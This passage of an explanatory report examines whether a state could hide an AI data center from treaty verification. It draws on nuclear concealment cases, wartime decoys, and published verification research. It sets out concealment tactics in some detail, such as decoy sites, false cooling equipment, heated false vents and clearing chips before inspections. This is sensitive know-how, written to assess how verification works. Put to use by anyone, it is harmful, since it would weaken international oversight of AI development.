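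The IAEA could not confirm that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor at Deir el-Zour until Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors dig. The cooling equipment they uncovered fits a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor "was almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*, 2026). The agency's board unanimously closed its investigation on September 9, 2026 (Liechtenstein, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past secret nuclear*, 2026).

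The reactor's fuel stayed hidden much longer than the reactor. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter asked where Syria would have obtained its uranium, and the officials had nothing they could share. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about a store outside Damascus, and inspectors found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal there, made into fuel rods. Grossi said they had to "tear down walls" to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). By then, Israel and the United States had been watching a suspected store, known as Site 99, for two years, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Uranium metal needs no cooling tower or large power supply, so a satellite has little to detect.

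### Iran's buried halls

Iran hid its enrichment plants by putting them underground. An enrichment plant uses thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. At Natanz, in central Iran, workers dug pits, built two halls of tens of thousands of square meters in them, and covered the roofs with concrete and earth.

An Iranian opposition group revealed the nuclear site at Natanz in August 2002, about two years after work began. That December, Albright and a colleague published commercial satellite images that showed its halls in a pit, still uncovered. A data center hall would fit in the same kind of pit, and it would be just as visible to satellites until the builders closed the roof.

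Iran built its Fordow nuclear site, near the city of Qom, in tunnels inside a mountain. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the site on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran had sent the IAEA a short letter about it. American officials said they had been watching it for years. Iran told inspectors that construction had started in the second half of 2007, but the IAEA replied that it had satellite images of building work there between 2002 and 2004, and of more work from 2006 onward. The images could not show what was inside the mountain, but they cast doubt on Iran's account of when the project began.

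Analysts can sometimes track underground work by watching activity around the entrance. After an explosion damaged a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in 2020, Iran began building a replacement deep inside a nearby mountain. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* describes how researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation used software to count vehicles in 84 satellite images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. They concluded that work started between August 30 and September 14, 2020, and found nine times as many vehicles at the site over the next three months. They took a drop in the count in spring 2021 as one sign that the main digging was finished, and estimated that the hall would need another 18 to 24 months.

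Vehicle counts are much better evidence here than at a working data center, because hundreds of construction workers have to travel and park somewhere, while a few dozen staff may run a whole data center. Analysts could use the counts to measure the pace of a project that Iran had announced, but not to determine its purpose. By September 2025 they still disagreed about whether the site was an assembly plant, a secret enrichment plant or a store for uranium, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, September 26, 2025* (2025). They estimated that the halls were 80 to 100 meters deep, and the IAEA had never inspected them.

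Being underground also did not protect the older plants once their locations were known. Strikes in June 2025 destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, according to an assessment by Albright's institute reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

### Suburbs on the roofs of Boeing and Lockheed

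During the Second World War, the United States disguised two of its largest aircraft factories to protect them from Japanese bombers. At Boeing's Plant 2 in Seattle, a team under the architect and Hollywood set designer John Detlie built a false neighborhood on the roof, with streets, trees and dozens of houses, many of them shorter than a person. It covered about 26 acres (105,000 square meters), five times the roof area assumed earlier for a 100 MW data center. At Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, army engineers under Colonel John Ohmer stretched netting and painted canvas over buildings and parking lots to make them look like farmland and suburban streets.

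The projects prove that a country can cover a very large factory while it keeps running, but Japan never bombed either plant, so we don't know whether the disguise would have fooled anyone. Both factories were famous before the war, so the aim was to confuse a bomber crew that had a few minutes to find its target. An analyst has much longer and can compare the scene with pictures from before the work. Two photographs taken from different angles would also have revealed the height of the houses.

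A solid deck with fake houses on it would also block the airflow that a modern data center's cooling equipment needs, so the owner would have to leave large openings and disguise them too.

### Maskirovka, from the Kremlin to Cuba

The Soviet Union treated deception as a routine part of military planning and called it *maskirovka*. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia*, published in the 1970s, defines it as measures to mislead an enemy about the presence, location, condition and readiness of forces and military facilities, and about the command's plans. The usual methods were concealment, imitation, feints and false information. Soviet manuals required the deception to be active, convincing, continuous and varied. Syria failed to meet the requirement for continuity, since somebody photographed the reactor before the false walls went up.

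The Kremlin in Moscow is an early example of a disguised fixed site. After Germany invaded in June 1941, a group under the architect Boris Iofan covered the golden domes, painted the walls to look like rows of ordinary houses, and gave Lenin's tomb a false upper story. German bombs still hit the Kremlin several times. The Germans had good maps of Moscow, and the camouflage could not hide the bend in the river beside the Kremlin.

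The Soviet missile deployment in Cuba in 1962 used far more of the doctrine. James Hansen writes in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* that planners named the operation Anadyr, after a river in the Soviet Arctic, and issued some units skis and fur-lined coats so that even the troops would expect to go north. Ships' captains learned their destination from sealed orders at sea. The soldiers stayed below deck during the day, despite the heat. Soviet diplomats assured the Americans that only defensive weapons were going to Cuba.

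The deception worked much better at sea than on land. The first missiles arrived in early September, and on October 14 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites near San Cristóbal. Reports from agents and refugees about long objects on trailers had helped direct the flight there. The missile crews had laid out their equipment in the open in much the same pattern as in the Soviet Union, so analysts recognized it quickly. Bad weather and American fear of Soviet air defenses had kept U-2s away from the area since September 5, which partly explains the delay of about five weeks.

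A state that builds its data centers to a standard design would risk the same mistake, because analysts could match a secret hall to a declared one. Epoch AI already matches Amazon's data centers by their design.

### What gave the sites away

| Case | How long the secret lasted | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar | Nearly six years | Photographs from the ground |
| Natanz | About two years | An opposition group |
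| Fordow | At least three years in public, less from intelligence agencies | Secret intelligence |
| Boeing, Lockheed and the Kremlin | No secret to keep | Their locations were already known |
| Missiles in Cuba | About five weeks after arrival | Reports from people in Cuba, then aerial photographs |

Human sources supplied the decisive clue at Al Kibar and the publicly known clue at Natanz, and they told photographers where to look in Cuba. Imagery was very good for checking their reports. Epoch AI finds data centers in a similar way, but its tips come from permits and news stories instead of spies.

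Insiders could also expose a secret data center. Construction workers, technicians and chip suppliers would all know something about it, and any of them could take a photograph. A picture of server racks would be less conclusive than one of a reactor vessel, because the same racks might stand in any data center. The picture would need to show a window, duct or roof beam that an analyst could match to overhead images of the building, as at Al Kibar.

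### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Analysts can also see a secret site where there is none. In August 1998, news reports revealed that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building an underground reactor or plutonium plant at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometers from Yongbyon. Satellite images showed a huge excavation and thousands of workers. North Korea first demanded $300 million for a visit, but after months of talks it agreed to inspections in March 1999, while the United States announced more food aid and a potato-growing project.

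An American team spent several days there in May 1999 and found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that it held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or unfinished, and that the tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a reactor of the North Korean type. North Korea had had nine months to remove any equipment, but it could not easily have changed the tunnels' size and shape. A second visit in May 2000 found the tunnels still empty. The State Department never established what they were for, and did not rule out that North Korea could later adapt them for nuclear use.

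The images correctly showed a big underground project. The mistake was inferring from a large hole that the project was a reactor. An excavation is even weaker evidence of a data center, because mines, bunkers, rail tunnels and hydroelectric plants also require excavation.

An inspection would also be less conclusive. Server racks arrive by truck, so almost any dry tunnel with a good road could hold them, as the old mine at Lefdal does. Inspectors who found empty tunnels could report that no data center was there that day, but to rule out a later installation they would have to come back or keep watching for power lines and cooling pipes.

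Suspicions about a site can last for years if no one inspects it. A 2015 report in *Der Spiegel* claimed that Syria might have an underground reactor or enrichment plant near Qusayr. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues studied commercial images of the site for *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?* Some of what they saw was consistent with the claims, but they could not confirm any of them, and the site's purpose remained unknown.

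### Twenty-five megawatts, then and now

Al Kibar's 25 MW of heat equals that of a data center with about 25,000 H100e, by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio. If the water warmed by 10 °C, the reactor would have needed about 0.6 cubic meters of it per second, as much as Green Mountain's data center at Rennesøy. A pipe slightly over 60 centimeters across could carry that. The discharge would warm a river flowing at 300 cubic meters per second by an average of only about 0.02 °C once mixed. So a state has already built and buried a cooling system big enough for a data center two and a half times the size of the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can detect. Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power, would need 30 cubic meters of water per second, far more than any disguised site in the public record.

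Al Kibar is good evidence about hiding the equipment, but the reactor never ran, so we can't tell whether its heat would have been visible.

Data centers also differ from reactors in their need for electricity. A reactor makes its own heat and needs power mainly for pumps and other equipment, whereas a data center must bring in all the energy it releases as heat. At 25 MW this is a modest problem, because a three-phase line at 110 kilovolts would carry only about 130 amps in each conductor, and the owner could bury it. At a gigawatt the line would have to carry 40 times the current or run at a much higher voltage, and the substation would be far larger.

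Construction would be easier to hide at a data center than at a reactor, because the owner can finish the building before bringing in the equipment. At Al Kibar, Syria had to build the reactor's heavy concrete and steel core before it could close the false shell around it. Servers are also easier to remove. After the raid on Al Kibar, the shape of the concrete confirmed that the site had been a reactor, but removing the racks from a data hall leaves little more than an empty warehouse.

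The biggest change since 2007 is daily satellite imagery, which helps analysts. Six years of daily coverage of a site like Al Kibar could produce more than 2,000 images, some almost certainly taken before the false walls went up. Most would be too coarse to show pipes or ducts, but they would reveal when the building changed shape. Commercial companies now also sell radar and thermal images.

More images help only if somebody looks at them. James Crawford, who founded the imagery company Orbital Insight, once estimated that checking the whole Earth every day would take 8 million analysts, or one for every 64 square kilometers. Software can do much of that work, but as the false alarm calculation showed, it leaves people with many ordinary buildings to rule out. In 2005 the Americans could limit their search to one province because they had spent years following North Korean nuclear officials.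 A government looking for a secret data center would need an equally good lead, perhaps from chip shipments.

### The sites nobody found

All the hidden sites described here eventually became known. Any site that stayed secret would be missing from the record, and this selection effect makes hiding look harder than it is.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that states hide 20 sites at the same time, and that each has a 10 percent chance of coming to light in any year while it is still secret. After ten years:

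Sites found = 20 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 13

In a hypothetical group of 20 hidden sites, the average site would stay secret for ten years. Thirteen would have been discovered so far, after an average of 4.6 years, and seven would still be secret. A historian who knew only about the 13 might conclude that hidden sites stay secret for less than five years on average.

Some omissions bias the record in the other direction, by undercounting detections. Intelligence agencies often don't announce that they have found a site, because doing so could expose a source or warn the owner. The United States identified Al Kibar in spring 2007 and did not disclose it publicly for about a year. Agencies may also have found other sites whose owners still believe they are secret, and a public list would omit those.

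Wars, changes of government and opened archives occasionally reveal a site that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The Syrian uranium is one example. Another is the store of nuclear warheads in Cuba, which American analysts never located during the 1962 missile crisis, although they found the missiles. *One Minute to Midnight* (2008), a history by Michael Dobbs, reports that American planes photographed the main warhead store, near the town of Bejucal. Analysts dismissed it partly because it had only a single fence and they expected nuclear weapons to have much heavier security, an expectation Assad also relied on decades later.

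The most relevant late discovery is Iraq's uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Its large electromagnets used a great deal of electricity and turned it into heat, much as a data center does. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, later explained that Tarmiya had no security fence of its own and no visible power supply. Iraq had placed it inside a larger military zone and powered it through underground cables from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away. Western intelligence did not learn what the plant was for until after the war, when Iraq had to let inspectors in.

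## Decoys in war, and what a decoy data center would need

Iraq hid Tarmiya's purpose by removing the signs that analysts looked for. A decoy puts those signs at a harmless site instead. Armies have used decoys with some success, but mostly against pilots and missile crews who had minutes to choose a target. An analyst looking for a data center could study the same site for years.

### British fires and German bombers

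During the Second World War, Britain built false airfields, factories and burning towns to draw German bombers away from the real ones. *Multi-disciplinary site investigations of WW2 Allied aerial bombing decoy sites*, by Wisniewski, Pringle and colleagues, puts the total at 797 sites. Some had dummy aircraft for daytime raids, and others had lamps laid out at night like a runway. After the raid on Coventry in November 1940, a department under Colonel John Turner added "Starfish" sites, which burned coal and oil in open country to imitate a city on fire. There were 237 by the end of the war, according to Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light*. German crews had orders to drop more incendiaries on any fire they saw, so these decoys only had to burn at the right time and place.

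The Air Ministry, which was responsible for the decoys, counted 521 attacks on night sites, with about 900 tonnes of bombs, and 47 attacks on daytime sites, with 117 tonnes. Most raids came at night, so the difference doesn't prove that decoys worked better in the dark. Colin Dobinson, whose history of the program Wisniewski and colleagues cite, estimated that decoys diverted 5 percent of the German bombing effort. The Air Ministry's total of just over 1,000 tonnes would be 5 percent of about 20,000 tonnes, but Germany dropped considerably more than that on Britain. Either Dobinson included bombs that the Air Ministry left out, or the true share was smaller.

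### Scud launchers in Iraq

In 1991, Iraq used decoys to protect a few mobile Scud missile launchers from American aircraft. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed at least nine more. After the war, Iraq declared only 19. UN inspectors destroyed ten of those and confirmed that Iraq had destroyed the other nine. Even American estimates on the eve of the war, in the mid-thirties, were less than half the number claimed destroyed. The survey found no indisputable proof that aircraft operating on their own had destroyed any launchers. UN inspectors found no hard evidence of it either, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992).

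UN observers on the ground couldn't tell Iraq's best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards (23 meters). But many of the false claims didn't involve decoys. At a press conference on January 30, 1991, the American command showed a video of what it said were at least three launchers, and possibly seven, but they were probably fuel trucks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991) attributes the false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating where there were many other vehicles. Nobody has established how many of the mistakes each caused.

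The limits of the aircraft's sensors also made launchers hard to find. In a trial before the war, crews flying at night said a real launcher was "virtually impossible to find," even with its exact coordinates. During the war, crews on patrol saw 42 missile launches but located the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

### Tanks in Kosovo

Decoys explain even less of the gap between claims and evidence in Kosovo. When its air campaign against Yugoslavia ended in June 1999, NATO said that it had hit 110 tanks. Its assessment team then visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results:

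| What NATO's team concluded | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found at the site | 26 |
| Hit supported by other evidence | 67 |
| Second report of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoy | 9 |

Only 5 percent of the reports were found to involve decoys. The share would be 38 percent if all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, but nothing suggests that they did.

NATO was also judging its own success. For the 67 hits without a wreck, it accepted a pilot's report if one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, and argued that Yugoslav forces had removed the damaged vehicles. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000) lists the 26 wrecks as 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Dejevsky (2000), in *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, reports that a US Air Force document listed 58 accurate hits on all kinds of mobile targets, compared with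 the 744 that NATO had confirmed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* describes that document as a working draft.

Yugoslav forces used decoys. A NATO pilot who flew over Kosovo recalled in NDU Press (2019) that the decoys multiplied as the war went on, and Dejevsky describes a fake bridge made of plastic sheeting that NATO bombed many times. But it is hard to tell from the totals how much the decoys helped.

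### Ukraine and Iran

A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post in August 2022 that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Russian drones spotted the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The count covers only a few weeks and comes from the side that built the decoys.

Russia and Ukraine have also used inflatable and wooden tanks, according to Scientific American. The magazine's account of satellite imagery in the 2026 war with Iran describes pictures of strike damage but doesn't mention Iranian decoys. It reports that Planet delayed releasing images from parts of the Middle East by 14 days, which would make it harder for outsiders to check quickly whether a strike had hit something real.

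### Drawing fire and surviving study

Getting an enemy to bomb a decoy or fire a missile at it is much easier than fooling an analyst who can wait for a better picture. A German crew saw a Starfish fire once, at night, from thousands of feet up. The Russian crews apparently fired at wooden launchers after seeing them in drone video.

Iraq's decoys came closest to fooling analysts over a longer period, because American intelligence did not learn the full extent of the program until some months after the war. But the launchers and their decoys moved around, so analysts could seldom look at the same vehicle in the same place twice. When the Defense Intelligence Agency reviewed the available imagery later in 1991, it concluded that many of the reported kills were of similar-looking vehicles. In Kosovo, NATO identified nine decoys within about three months of its people arriving there.

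A decoy data center couldn't move, so it would have to look right in every image for years, including those taken during construction. Corner reflectors could supply a strong radar echo, but the building would also have to look real in thermal images. None of the wartime decoys faced a comparable test. A successful decoy data center could still exist without analysts knowing, because they would have recorded it as a real site.

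### Empty halls, false chillers and false factories

A state that had agreed to a limited number of inspections could build empty data centers to use up the visits. Each would need the outdoor equipment that Epoch AI looks for. The state might lose little when inspectors found no chips inside, because an unfinished or unused data center is not proof of cheating. The decoys would help a state that was hiding computing power, provided that inspectors already suspected the real site or soon would.

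False cooling equipment at a working site would mainly help a state that wanted to exaggerate its computing capacity, whether to deter a rival, impress investors or have something to give up in negotiations. North Korea, for example, got food aid around the time it let inspectors into the empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri. About 60 empty chiller housings like those at Colossus 2 would add 100 MW of cooling to an analyst's estimate. The size of the building limits how much cooling an owner could plausibly fake, as the overestimate at Fairwater showed. Chip sales also limit the bluff, because a state that claimed to have half a million chips must have bought or made them.

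A state could also hide chips by adding false cooling equipment to its known data centers. Suppose sales records show that a country bought 300,000 chips, and it puts 100,000 of them in a secret site. If its known data centers appear to have room for only 200,000, analysts will look for the rest. False chillers at the known sites would make them appear to have room for all 300,000, so analysts would have no reason to search.

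Disguising a real data center as a different kind of industrial site would be useful only for hiding it. The Los Angeles Times' *Foe Skilled at Trickery, Decoys Show* describes a loose precedent. British military sources claimed in January 1991 that Iraq had changed the outlines of some buildings to resemble communications centers, factories and chemical weapons plants. The sources were unnamed and speaking during a war. The aim also differed, because Iraq presumably wanted the buildings to look worth bombing, while a disguised data center should avoid attracting attention.

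The cover story would also have to explain the power lines, the fans and the constant heat. The owner could credibly claim to run a cold-storage warehouse or a smelter, but not an ordinary warehouse. The site would also need deliveries and workers, and the most convincing way to get them would be to run a real business on part of it, as in Patel's example of the aluminum mill.

### How many inspections decoys absorb

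The value of empty sites depends on how many inspectors can visit. Suppose that they have a list of *N* sites that look alike, that one of them is real, and that they can inspect *k* of them. If they choose at random and always recognize the real site when they get there:

Chance of finding it = k ÷ N

With 20 decoys and one real site, five inspections have a 5 ÷ 21 chance of finding it, or 24 percent. If a thermal satellite first rules out half of the decoys because they are cold, 11 sites remain and the chance rises to 5 ÷ 11, or 45 percent. For a sensor that rules out any share *s* of the decoys:

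Chance of finding it = k ÷ (1 + (1 − s) × (N − 1))

The table gives the results for five inspections.

| Decoys | No sensor | Sensor rules out half | Sensor rules out 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 45% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 45% |

Ruling out half the decoys helps almost as much as doubling the number of inspections. With 20 decoys, ruling out 90 percent leaves two decoys and the real site, and the inspectors can visit all three.

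A sensor could also wrongly rule out the real site. If it did so one time in ten, the 45 percent in the first row would fall to 41 percent, which is still far better than 24 percent.

Repeated inspections make decoys less useful, as long as the chips stay where they are. Inspectors making five visits a year would have a 95 percent chance of finding the real site among 21 within four years, and would have seen every site by the end of the fifth year. If the state moved the chips to a randomly chosen site each year, the four-year chance would fall to 66 percent. But for a site with 100 MW of IT power, that would mean moving about 72,000 H100s and their servers every year, and someone might notice the move.

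The formula assumes that the real site is on the list. If it isn't, visiting the listed sites won't find it, and the decoys are a waste of money. Decoys also help little if the list is already long. Adding 20 decoys to the 1,000 false alarms in the earlier search example would reduce the chance of picking any particular real site by only about 2 percent of its previous value. The ordinary factories and bitcoin mines on the list would already act as decoys, much as the fuel trucks did in Iraq.

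### The price of realism

Heating a decoy costs little compared with building a real data center. At an assumed electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour, turning 100 MW into heat for a year would cost:

100 MW × 8,760 hours × $60 ≈ $53 million

A real site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $3.8 billion for 100 MW, according to Epoch AI's cost model. Servers and networking account for $2.6 billion of that, and the building, land and utility works for the other $1.2 billion. A year of heat for a decoy would therefore cost about 1.4 percent as much as the real site.

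The wartime decoys needed far less energy because they had to work for only a few hours. One type of Starfish fire had 480 gallons of oil, which holds enough energy to provide 100 MW of heat for about 13 minutes.

The building would cost much more than the heat. A decoy that copied everything except the computing equipment would cost about $1.2 billion, and 20 of them would cost $24 billion, more than six times as much as the site they were protecting. The owner could leave out whatever satellites can't see, such as the indoor power equipment, and install empty generator housings. That might make each decoy several times cheaper, but it would still be a large construction project.

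The decoy would also need a real power connection. 100 MW of heaters would need the same lines and transformers as 100 MW of chips, and 20 such decoys would take 2 gigawatts that the state could have used for computing. Where grid connections are scarce, as they were for xAI in Memphis, losing that power could matter more than the money.

An owner who was worried only about thermal satellites could get by with far less power by warming just the surfaces they can see. At Masley's minimum heat loss of 10 watts per square meter for each degree, keeping 3,300 square meters of false vents 10 °C warmer than their surroundings would take at least:

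3,300 m² × 10 °C × 10 W ≈ 330,000 W, or 0.33 MW

Wind would increase the heat loss, but even 1 MW would cost only about $500,000 a year. The fans would have to stay still or turn slowly, since a strong flow of air would carry the heat away. An analyst who saw motionless fans above warm vents would have good reason to suspect a decoy, and so would anyone with access to the site's electricity records. The owner would need to use the full 100 MW only if an opponent could make these checks.

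A cryptocurrency mine might be the best decoy. It gives off real heat, needs a real power connection and earns back at least part of what it spends on electricity. Inspectors would find working computers inside, though not AI chips, and the owner could truthfully explain why they were there.

### Attention and leaks

The main argument against decoys is that they draw attention to the program they are supposed to protect. An unsuspected site is safer alone, because 20 unexplained construction projects could prompt a search that finds it. Iraq's experience supports this. According to the U.S. Air Force, most parts of the mobile Scud operation and many parts of the nuclear program were in inconspicuous places, which did not draw attention as heavily guarded sites did. The main American target list on the eve of the war had only two nuclear sites, and UN inspectors later uncovered 21 facilities.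 Iraq also used decoy facilities, but most of the sites that escaped notice did so because they looked unimportant.

Every decoy also adds builders, electricians and guards who might talk. If each site had a 2 percent chance per year of leaking, a single secret site would have about a 10 percent chance of exposure over five years. Adding 20 decoys would raise the chance of at least one leak to about 88 percent. Most leaks would come from the decoys and wouldn't reveal where the chips were, but they would still expose the state's deception, and the details of one decoy might help analysts recognize the rest.

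Large decoy programs can stay secret for a while. Many Iraqi soldiers must have known about the false launchers, yet the Americans didn't learn the full story until after the fighting ended. But that war lasted only six weeks, and a data center's decoys would have to stay secret for years.

Attracting attention is a serious problem for a state with one unsuspected site, but less so for a state whose rivals already have a short list of suspected sites and a limited number of inspections. A bluffing state wants the attention, but it risks a rival believing the bluff and responding by building more data centers of its own or attacking the fake.

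## Researchers' assessments and treaty rules on concealment

Several groups that study how to verify AI agreements have assessed whether a state could hide a data center. None of them tested this on a disguised building, so their conclusions depend on their reasoning. Much of their disagreement comes from considering sites of different sizes.

### Why some researchers expect large sites to be found

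Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale data centers are hard to keep secret because they need thousands of builders and very large cooling systems. About 3,000 people were working on the Abilene site in July 2025, and they came from several organizations, which makes vetting difficult. Epoch AI concludes that the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project is misleading because a data center of this size would be much harder to hide.

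The Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent for whether a large workforce gives a secret away. It employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making, and the American public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years. How much a large workforce matters depends on how likely each worker is to talk. If each of 3,000 workers had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of telling a foreign government, the chance of at least one leak over two years would be 45 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it would be 95 percent in a single year. Many builders would also have nothing to tell, because someone pouring concrete for what they were told is a factory may never see a server.

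AI data centers commonly put their cooling equipment outside, but Epoch AI goes too far in saying that they have to. Its reason is that the racks are so power-dense that blowing air out of the sides of the building isn't enough, but liquid can carry heat from a dense rack to radiators anywhere in the building. The owner is limited by the area of the openings, which would be 1,400 to 3,300 square meters at 100 MW. This is a serious problem at a gigawatt but a modest one at 10 MW, so Epoch AI's argument has little bearing on smaller sites.

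In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of visual satellite detection as "High" and estimate that it would take less than a year to set up. The rating covers spotting the construction of data centers, chip factories and power plants. It is a rough estimate of practicality, not a detection rate, and they caution that data centers may look like other industrial buildings.

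Elsewhere in the same work, Scher and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about detecting secret sites. They write that detection is unlikely to be the "load-bearing part" of verification, because a state could too easily build a secret site or hide AI chips among other computers. Detection might work if an agreement only had to cover sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, which would draw about 60 MW by their figures. They expect a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, and could probably disguise its extra cooling equipment too.

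A state could then link 20 such clusters to match the computing power of 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart also cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, computing that needs 6 MW today would need about 2.3 MW in two years. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead, because fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones.

Some researchers hope that heat will reveal sites that are already out of view. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call infrared imaging "particularly promising" because the heat from AI chips is difficult to mask. But they also list ways a state could defeat remote sensing, including building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, and disguising a data center as a power plant. The owner can't get rid of the heat, but a satellite can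 detect it only if it warms a surface in view.

### Hidden sites of 10 to 100 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, "cannot be ruled out," though they think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult. Their conclusion is cautious because their standard is ruling sites out "with full confidence," which is almost never possible.

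It is also based on chip counts, with no evidence about how well a disguise would work. Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million advanced chips to specific companies. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million of these would remain unaccounted for after further work, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit rules out very little, because a million H100s would need about a gigawatt, nearly as much as Colossus 2, the largest known site. Most of the missing chips probably belong to ordinary small owners, so the true limit is likely much lower, but nobody has calculated it.

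The range from 10,000 to 100,000 H100e matters because it spans the amount of computing that some proposed treaties would forbid. In Parshall's example, 20,000 H100s complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in two years. At that rate, 10,000 would take four years and 100,000 about five months. Better training methods would shorten the time needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year.

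Teague and colleagues write that disguising a data center as ordinary industry "presents an even lower barrier" than building one underground, and they consider both much easier than building one underwater. They reason that the servers can arrive in normal shipments, workers can come and go without seeming out of place, and the construction would attract little notice. They make this argument in one paragraph at the end of a paper about the seabed and cite no test or example.

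Almost any hidden data center on land would be easier to build and maintain than the underwater one Teague and colleagues studied. The underwater site's owner would need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay large power cables, and would have trouble making repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many faults in such clusters need a technician to unplug something or clean a cable. Technicians could reach the equipment far more easily in a data center disguised as a factory. A site on land could still be difficult, though, and Teague and colleagues concede that it might be easier to detect once it was running.

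Electricity also limits the choice of disguise. Parshall's rule is that a host must use at least five times as much power as the cluster it hides. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States could hide 20,000 H100s under this rule. They are refineries, chemical plants, steel mills, smelters and chip factories, all in heavily documented industries. About half of these sites generate that power themselves, so a utility's meters would not record it. Teague and colleagues consider 150 MW for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would need a host using at least 750 MW under the same rule. A state could avoid the limit by converting most of a smelter, as in Dylan Patel's example, but the plant would then produce much less metal.

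These researchers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are a small group who draw on one another's work. Teague and colleagues thank Aaron Scher and Mauricio Baker, two of the other researchers discussed here, for their input. Koopmanschap and Barten base their framework on a treaty draft that Scher led, and Scher and Thiergart cite earlier work on satellites by Wasil and colleagues. An intelligence analyst who has searched for disguised factories might judge the problem quite differently, but would probably not be free to publish.

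### Imagery as a reason to inspect

Other researchers think satellites should mainly tell inspectors where to go. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues place satellite and aerial images among 15 supplementary methods, which an owner could clearly get around or which cover too little on their own. They rely more on devices in or attached to the chips, and on people, through whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

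Satellites would still make hiding harder because avoiding them takes extra work. Baker and colleagues point out that an owner who builds underground or imitates another kind of facility would probably need more money and more accomplices, any of whom could talk. This is compatible with what Teague and colleagues say, because they compare a disguised factory with a seabed site, while Baker and colleagues compare it with an ordinary data center. There are already many possible informants, since OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce this number by taking over research and engineering work.

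Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite imagery routinely to check what governments declare and to plan its visits. Imagery has also been used on a smaller scale within the United States, at xAI's Colossus site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, aerial photographs showed more gas turbines there than xAI had permission for, and after the public complained, xAI began dismantling the extra ones. The photographs gave residents a specific number to complain about, though they couldn't force xAI to act.

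The same approach could work on a short list of suspect sites. A foreign inspectorate could not visit every American factory, but within a year or two it could visit the fifty or so that Parshall identifies. Images could help inspectors decide which to visit first, for example by showing which plants had added cooling equipment without any sign of extra production.

Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, before the owner could remove the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an owner might keep chips in a secret room, or move them during an inspection to an area that inspectors would not check again. It suggests inspecting anything that leaves the site. The 10,000 H100s in a small 10 MW site fit in 1,250 servers, which weigh about 160 tonnes and would fill roughly ten trucks. Disconnecting and packing the servers would take much longer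 than driving them away, so a few days' notice could be enough to clear the site, but a few hours would not. Satellites could monitor the gates, but they might miss ten trucks leaving at night.

### The military complex in southwest Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that the military command complex China is building in southwest Beijing could hide a secret data center. Webster cites Financial Times reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Its official purpose would explain the guards, and a nearby lake could supply cooling water and partly mask the heat.

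Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but describes the review behind that statement as preliminary and non-specialist. The article shows only that a large data center might fit there and that China would have a good cover story for it.

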